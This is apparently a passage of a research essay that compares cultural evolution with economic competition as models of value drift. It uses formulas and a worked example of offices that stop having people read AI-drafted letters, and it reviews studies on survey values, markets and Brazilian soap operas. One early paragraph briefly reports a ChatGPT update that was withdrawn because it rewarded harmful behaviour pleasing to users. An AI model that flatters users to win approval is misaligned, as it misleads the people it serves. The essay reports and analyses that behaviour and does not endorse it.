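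The evidence that it made people worse off is much weaker. Neither the seven-week experiment on X nor the six-month experiment on three platforms detected an effect on well-being. Both changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone around them kept the old ones, so they could have missed harm that comes from living among angrier people. People's preferences about what to see are also an imperfect measure of what is good for them. For example, some users preferred not to hear from the other side.

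The ChatGPT update is clearer evidence of a measure that favoured harmful behaviour, but OpenAI withdrew the update because of that behaviour. Welfare therefore still affected what survived, but through the company's judgement rather than users' approval. Lopez's cases show that a pattern can spread while harming some of the people who spread it. They don't show that harmful personas spread faster than harmless ones, or that any difference has grown.

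In nearly all these cases, people still did much of the selecting, by clicking, pressing a button or posting a prompt. The larger loss of influence that Kulveit fears would come from choices that AI systems make for one another, and there is the least evidence about those choices.

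## Cultural evolution compared with economic competition as a model of value drift

A company may leave more of its decisions to AI mainly to save money, which economic competition naturally explains, or mainly because its managers see other companies doing so, which cultural evolution naturally explains. The two models share much of their mathematics, so it is hard to tell from the outcome which explanation is right.

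### Where the models agree and differ

The earlier equations for payoff-biased copying and for the growth of profitable firms are both forms of the replicator dynamics. If a practice brings an advantage of e, its share p changes in each round by a constant times e p(1 − p). The constant is β if people copy whoever earns more. If firms only reinvest their profits, it is 1/(1 + r̄), where r̄ is the average profit rate. When the two constants are equal, the practice spreads equally fast whether firms copy one another or some grow while others close.

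Success in the economic model is profit, while in the cultural model a practice succeeds if people copy it, and they may copy firms that are famous or simply numerous. What people admire can also change. Hanson points out in *Our Big Oops* that people still copy the world's elites, but that the signs of elite status seem to be drifting.

The economic model usually takes a wish for profit or leisure as given, whereas the cultural model treats it as another variant that people can learn from one another. Economic competition can therefore explain why a manager acts against her values, since a rival would otherwise take her customers, but not why her successor no longer holds those values.

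Cultural evolution also allows a practice to spread even when it harms the firms that adopt it. Suppose a practice costs firms 3 per cent, but managers find it impressive and copy it with a content bias of B = 0.05. Copying would spread the practice because 0.05 − 0.03 is positive, whereas growth and bankruptcy alone would remove it.

### Offices that stop reading what AI drafts

Imagine a large number of offices that use AI to draft letters and contracts. By custom, a person reads every draft before it goes out, but some offices have begun to skip this. Skipping saves 8 per cent of an office's costs, and the mistakes that get through cost it 3 per cent, so e = 0.05. Let p be the share of offices that skip the reading. With competition alone, and leaving out the constant for simplicity,

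Δp = e p(1 − p).

This is positive whenever some offices skip and others don't, so skipping spreads steadily from any starting point. Now suppose that offices also have a conformist bias of D = 0.2. As in the earlier model of a better practice among conformists,

Δp = p(1 − p)[e + D(2p − 1)],

and skipping spreads only if its share is already above (1 − e/D)/2.

| Advantage of skipping (e) | Competition alone: rounds from 1% to 50% | With conformity: share above which skipping spreads |
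|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 94 | 37.5% |
| 0.10 | 48 | 25% |
| 0.15 | 32 | 12.5% |
| 0.20 | 25 | 0% |

With an advantage of 0.05, the threshold is the same as in the earlier example. Once more than half of offices skip, conformity favours skipping, so the share of offices that skip would rise from 40 to 90 per cent in about 35 rounds, compared with 52 under competition alone.

Once e reaches 0.2 the protection is gone, but the norm doesn't collapse immediately. At exactly 0.2, skipping would take about 260 rounds to spread from 1 per cent of offices to half. At 0.25 it would take about 55 rounds, with only about 12 per cent of offices skipping after 40 rounds but 90 per cent after about 60. Someone who watched only the early rounds could easily conclude that the norm was safe.

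The timing of the costs also matters. If mistakes come to light only years later, for example in lawsuits, offices that compare results will see the 8 per cent saving but none of the losses. The threshold then falls to 30 per cent. If the mistakes cost 10 per cent, skipping would lose money overall but could still spread by imitation until the lawsuits arrived. Bankruptcies would eventually favour the offices that kept reading, if enough of them were left.

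An economist could object that managers in this example may be following profit rather than conforming. Clients might leave an office that skips the reading while nearly every other office does it, but stop caring once skipping is normal. The advantage of skipping would then be e + D(2p − 1), and competition between firms would produce the same threshold without any bias in how managers learn. So competition predicts that skipping will spread steadily from any starting share only if its advantage doesn't depend on how many other offices skip.

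### Observations that would tell them apart

One could look at offices whose clients can't find out whether anyone reads the drafts. If fear of losing clients sustained the norm, these offices should stop reading drafts as soon as that becomes profitable. If managers tend to do what most offices do, it should make little difference whether clients can find out.

Following the same offices over time would help to separate growth from learning. Suppose the share of documents that go out unread rises from 20 to 30 per cent. If no office has changed its rule, the offices that skip the reading must have taken business from the others, which is market selection. If every office has kept its share of the business, some must have changed their rule, and one would still have to ask whether they copied somebody or worked out the savings for themselves.

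Comparing two cities with the same costs but different histories would be a good test of conformity. Suppose 30 per cent of offices skip in one city and 45 per cent in the other, and e is 0.05 in both. The competition model predicts that skipping will rise in both cities, while the conformity model predicts that it will die out in the first and take over in the second.

A reversal would be even more informative. Suppose that nearly all offices skip, then a change in the law makes mistakes so expensive that e falls to −0.1. Reading returns under competition alone, but under conformity skipping lasts as long as more than 75 per cent of offices do it, even though every office would save money if they all went back to reading.

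Researchers who study changes in values rarely have such detailed records. They mostly compare countries, generations or places that a new influence reached at different times.

### Values in richer and poorer countries

If economic conditions determined values, countries should grow more alike as they reach similar incomes. Hanson's post *World Value Drift* discusses an analysis of 40 questions from the World Values Survey, which covered 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries' answers diverged on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread between countries grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

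Income per person doubled in both Hong Kong and Canada between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened from 0.20 to 0.30.

This counts against the idea that markets push every society towards the same values. The economy may still matter, since income was the strongest predictor of which countries had similar values. Location and religion became better predictors over the four decades, which suggests that people learn values from their neighbours and fellow believers. But neighbouring countries also trade and often have similar laws, so regional markets could produce the same pattern. Hong Kong's transfer from British to Chinese rule in 1997 could also have affected its values, whatever its income.

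The divergence may not be continuing. Among 33 countries with data for every decade, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s but did not clearly change after that. Income per person is a poor measure of competition, because a country can grow rich from oil while a few protected firms dominate the rest of the economy.

### Whether adults change their minds

National averages can shift because people change their minds or because older people die and younger ones replace them. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tried to separate the two with 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times over four years. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers to a question, they estimated

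E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁.

Here β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one, and φ measures how much of that prediction comes from the more recent answer. If people have settled views and their answers only vary around them, both earlier answers predict the last one equally well and φ is 0.5. If people change their minds and stay changed, the more recent answer predicts the last one better and φ is closer to 1.

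For most items φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40 per cent of items showed no evidence of lasting change. One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If they had only been wavering, about 129 would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The difference is about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, who seem to have changed their minds for good.

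The exceptions included more lasting changes in party membership and churchgoing, where other people help to keep up the new habit. People also changed their minds about gay rights while leading politicians were publicly changing theirs. That would fit prestige bias, although the issue was also constantly in the news. By contrast, opinion on legalizing marijuana seems to have shifted mainly because younger people replaced older ones.

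Population replacement changes views slowly. If 2 per cent of adults are replaced each year by newcomers who are 30 percentage points more likely to hold a view than the people they replace, support for the view rises by 0.6 points a year, or 6 in a decade. In 1972, more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the survey dropped the question. At 2 per cent a year, roughly half of the adult population would have been replaced over those decades, so replacement alone could have removed the view only if most of its supporters were old.

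Kiley and Vaisey's findings count against any model in which adults keep adjusting their values to whatever brings success, whether by copying successful people or by responding to the market. The findings fit a cultural model in which people learn most of their values when young. But they don't rule out an economic influence, because the economy people grow up in may affect the values they learn.

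If everybody's views moved by the same amount, the constant α would absorb the change and φ would stay the same, so the method would miss this kind of value drift. Errors in recording answers also push φ towards 0.5. A later analysis of more than 500 questions from the same survey found even stronger evidence of settled views, but four years is a short time to look for change. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) notes that surveys which follow people for longer have found changes after major life events.

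### Markets and fairness to strangers

The best-known evidence that markets are associated with particular values comes from experiments in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to wage earners in Missouri. Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, had 2,148 people play games for real money. In the simplest game, a player received a day's local wage and decided how much to give to an anonymous person, who had no say. Average gifts ranged from 26 to 47 per cent of the money.

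The researchers measured a community's involvement in markets by the share of its calories that people bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. In this game, gifts were about 3.4 points larger where that share was 20 percentage points higher, after allowing for income, wealth, education, religion and other differences. Market involvement accounted for about half of the variation between the 15 averages. The main exceptions were two populations in New Guinea, which made fairly generous offers although they bought little of their food.

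An economic model with fixed, selfish wants can't explain these gifts, because players gained nothing by being fair to someone who would never know who they were. Henrich and colleagues think norms of fairness spread through social learning because they make trade with strangers possible, which markets reward. They also think people came to hold these norms for their own sake.

But the study compares communities at one time, so fair-minded communities may have found it easier to trade. Cash may also have reminded people who often use it how people behave in a shop. Their gifts would then reflect a rule for one kind of situation more than a general concern for strangers.

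Newer studies have tried to come closer to establishing causation. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke (2023) counted how often the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies touched on ideas such as trade and money. He also counted how often it touched on universal values, such as justice and tolerance, as opposed to group values, such as family and obedience. Societies whose folklore mentioned markets more also gave more weight to universal values, even when the societies compared were less than 100 kilometres apart. Education did not show the same pattern, which suggests that the link with markets doesn't merely reflect modernization.

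The relationship is real but modest, with a partial correlation of 0.22, so markets account for about 5 per cent of the variation in universal values that remains after the basic controls. Enke's word counts also ignore context. A tale about a merchant who cheats his customers until they demand justice would count towards both markets and justice, even if the people who told it despised trade.

Enke also tested whether markets affect morals, and not just the reverse, by looking at societies near old trade routes and in ecologically varied areas, where people had more reason to trade. The results suggested that markets had some effect, though he calls this evidence tentative. Missionaries and storytellers traveled the trade routes too, so societies near them may have learned new values from visitors instead of developing them through trade.

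An experiment in Greenland avoids some of these problems by comparing people within the same villages. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022), researchers gave 543 people in 13 villages a chance to break rules. People who took part in markets behaved more honestly towards strangers and treated them the same as fellow villagers, while the others behaved better towards fellow villagers than towards strangers. A norm shared by the whole village can't explain a difference between its members. But people partly choose how they make a living, and those who already felt at ease with strangers may have been more likely to choose market work.

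In a review of this field, Enke reports a growing consensus that differences in universal values are partly "economically functional", meaning that people's morals tend to suit the way they produce things. Markets are only one possible reason for these differences, and Enke, writing for the IMF (2025), also links universal values to looser ties among relatives. In societies where people depend less on cousins, they may both trade more with strangers and care more about them, so family structure could explain some of the apparent effect of markets.

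### Brazilian soap operas and family size

The fall in family size is a good test because prices and imitation could both explain it. In Brazil, the average number of children per woman fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government never had a population control policy, and for a time advertising contraceptives was illegal.

La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, studied television's role in fertility in Brazil. The Globo network, which produced nearly all of the country's popular soap operas, reached different areas in different years. In their 2008 working paper, they analysed 115 of these soap operas and found that 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21 per cent had only one, far fewer than real Brazilian women had.

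In areas that Globo reached, women's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by 0.6 percentage points, or about 6 per cent of the average. The Inter-American Development Bank also reports the 0.6-point fall. Two more years of schooling were associated with a difference of about the same size. The effect was larger among poorer women and among those over 25, who seem to have stopped having children earlier rather than started later.

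Several checks suggest that this was more than coincidence. Births did not begin to fall before Globo arrived, and its presence in a neighbouring area made no difference. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name children after that year's characters. A rival network that showed mostly imported programmes had no clear effect on births. The fall was greatest among women close in age to the heroines, and in the years after soap operas about people who rose in society. Copying a glamorous character's family size looks very much like prestige bias.

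Some alternative explanations remain possible. Television also carries advertisements, and people who want an advertised refrigerator may decide they can't afford another child. The rival network carried advertising too, but it was the second to expand, so it may have reached many homes that already had Globo and added little.

Television can explain only a small part of the decline. The average number of children fell by 1.5, from 4.4 in 1980 to 2.9 in 1991. Six per cent of 4.4 is about a quarter of a child, so even if every area had first received Globo in those years, the soap operas would account for only about a sixth of the fall. La Ferrara and colleagues accept that rising education can explain a large share of the whole decline, although it doesn't match how fast fertility fell in different places.

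The influence was partly planned. Some of the writers were in trouble with the military government and used their plots to promote new ideas, including women's independence. The network wanted an audience, and viewers made decisions about their own families, but no one had to aim for a national birth rate of 2.3.

### Which model suits which kind of change

Competition is the better starting point for practices whose costs show up quickly in a firm's accounts. It explains why the practice changes and implies that the change will reverse if the costs do. Learning can still determine how fast the change happens, as it did for the Indian textile firms. Reading AI drafts fits this description only partly, because the savings are visible at once but the losses may not be.

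When conformity or punishment holds a norm in place, predicting whether it will change requires knowing how common each practice already is and how strongly people follow the majority, as well as which practice is more profitable. In the office example, with an advantage of 0.05, either everybody or nobody could end up reading. Profit still matters, because a large enough advantage removes the threshold. A forecast based on profit alone would probably be right about the direction of change but badly wrong about its timing.

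Preferences are the hardest thing for the economic model to explain. The evidence on fairness and family size suggests they respond to the economy, but not mainly because people with the wrong preferences go out of business. People learn what to want from parents, peers and soap operas, in circumstances the economy helps create. A cultural model describes this better, though none of these studies measured the whole process, from a change in the economy to a change in what children learn to value.

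### A model in which markets set payoffs and culture sets wants

The two models can be combined. Let v be the value that offices place on having a person read each draft, measured in the same units as the advantage of skipping. For simplicity, leave out conformity. Skipping then spreads if it saves more than people think the reading is worth:

Δp = p(1 − p)(e − v).

Now let staff learn this value from what they see around them. If everyone in a trade reads drafts, newcomers come to value it at V, and if nobody does, they come to value it at nothing. With a fraction m of the staff replaced in each round,

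Δv = m[V(1 − p) − v].

Suppose that V is 0.1 and nearly every office reads its drafts. The advantage of skipping rises to 0.12, stays there until nearly all offices skip, and then falls back to 0.05. If people's values were fixed, offices would start reading again, because 0.05 is less than the 0.1 they think reading is worth. But by now most staff have never worked in an office where anyone read the drafts, so v is close to zero and offices keep skipping. A temporary rise in the advantage of skipping has permanently changed what people value, though no office set out to change anyone's values.

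The speed depends on m. Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that experienced staff will seldom change their views, so most of the change would have to come from newcomers. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and nobody reads drafts any longer, half the old commitment will disappear in six to seven years. Values that people acquire in childhood would change more slowly.

Some recent work in economics has a similar structure. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026) propose that migration and economic change leave people with inherited traits that no longer suit their circumstances. Parents then adapt what they pass on, people learn from others outside the family, and some traits spread because those who have them do better. The Brazilian case could also run in the other direction. Globo competed for viewers with stories about small families, and those stories affected how many children viewers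 wanted, and presumably what else they bought.

The combined model can fit almost any history if researchers can adjust both e and v, so it is worth using only if they can measure v separately. They could compare recruits who joined similar offices at the same time, some where people read the drafts and some where they don't. They could tell all the recruits the same facts about how often the AI makes mistakes, then ask how much of the saving each would give up to have a person check. If the two groups' answers were still alike after several years, the recruits would not be learning what to value from the practice, and the simpler economic model would be enough.
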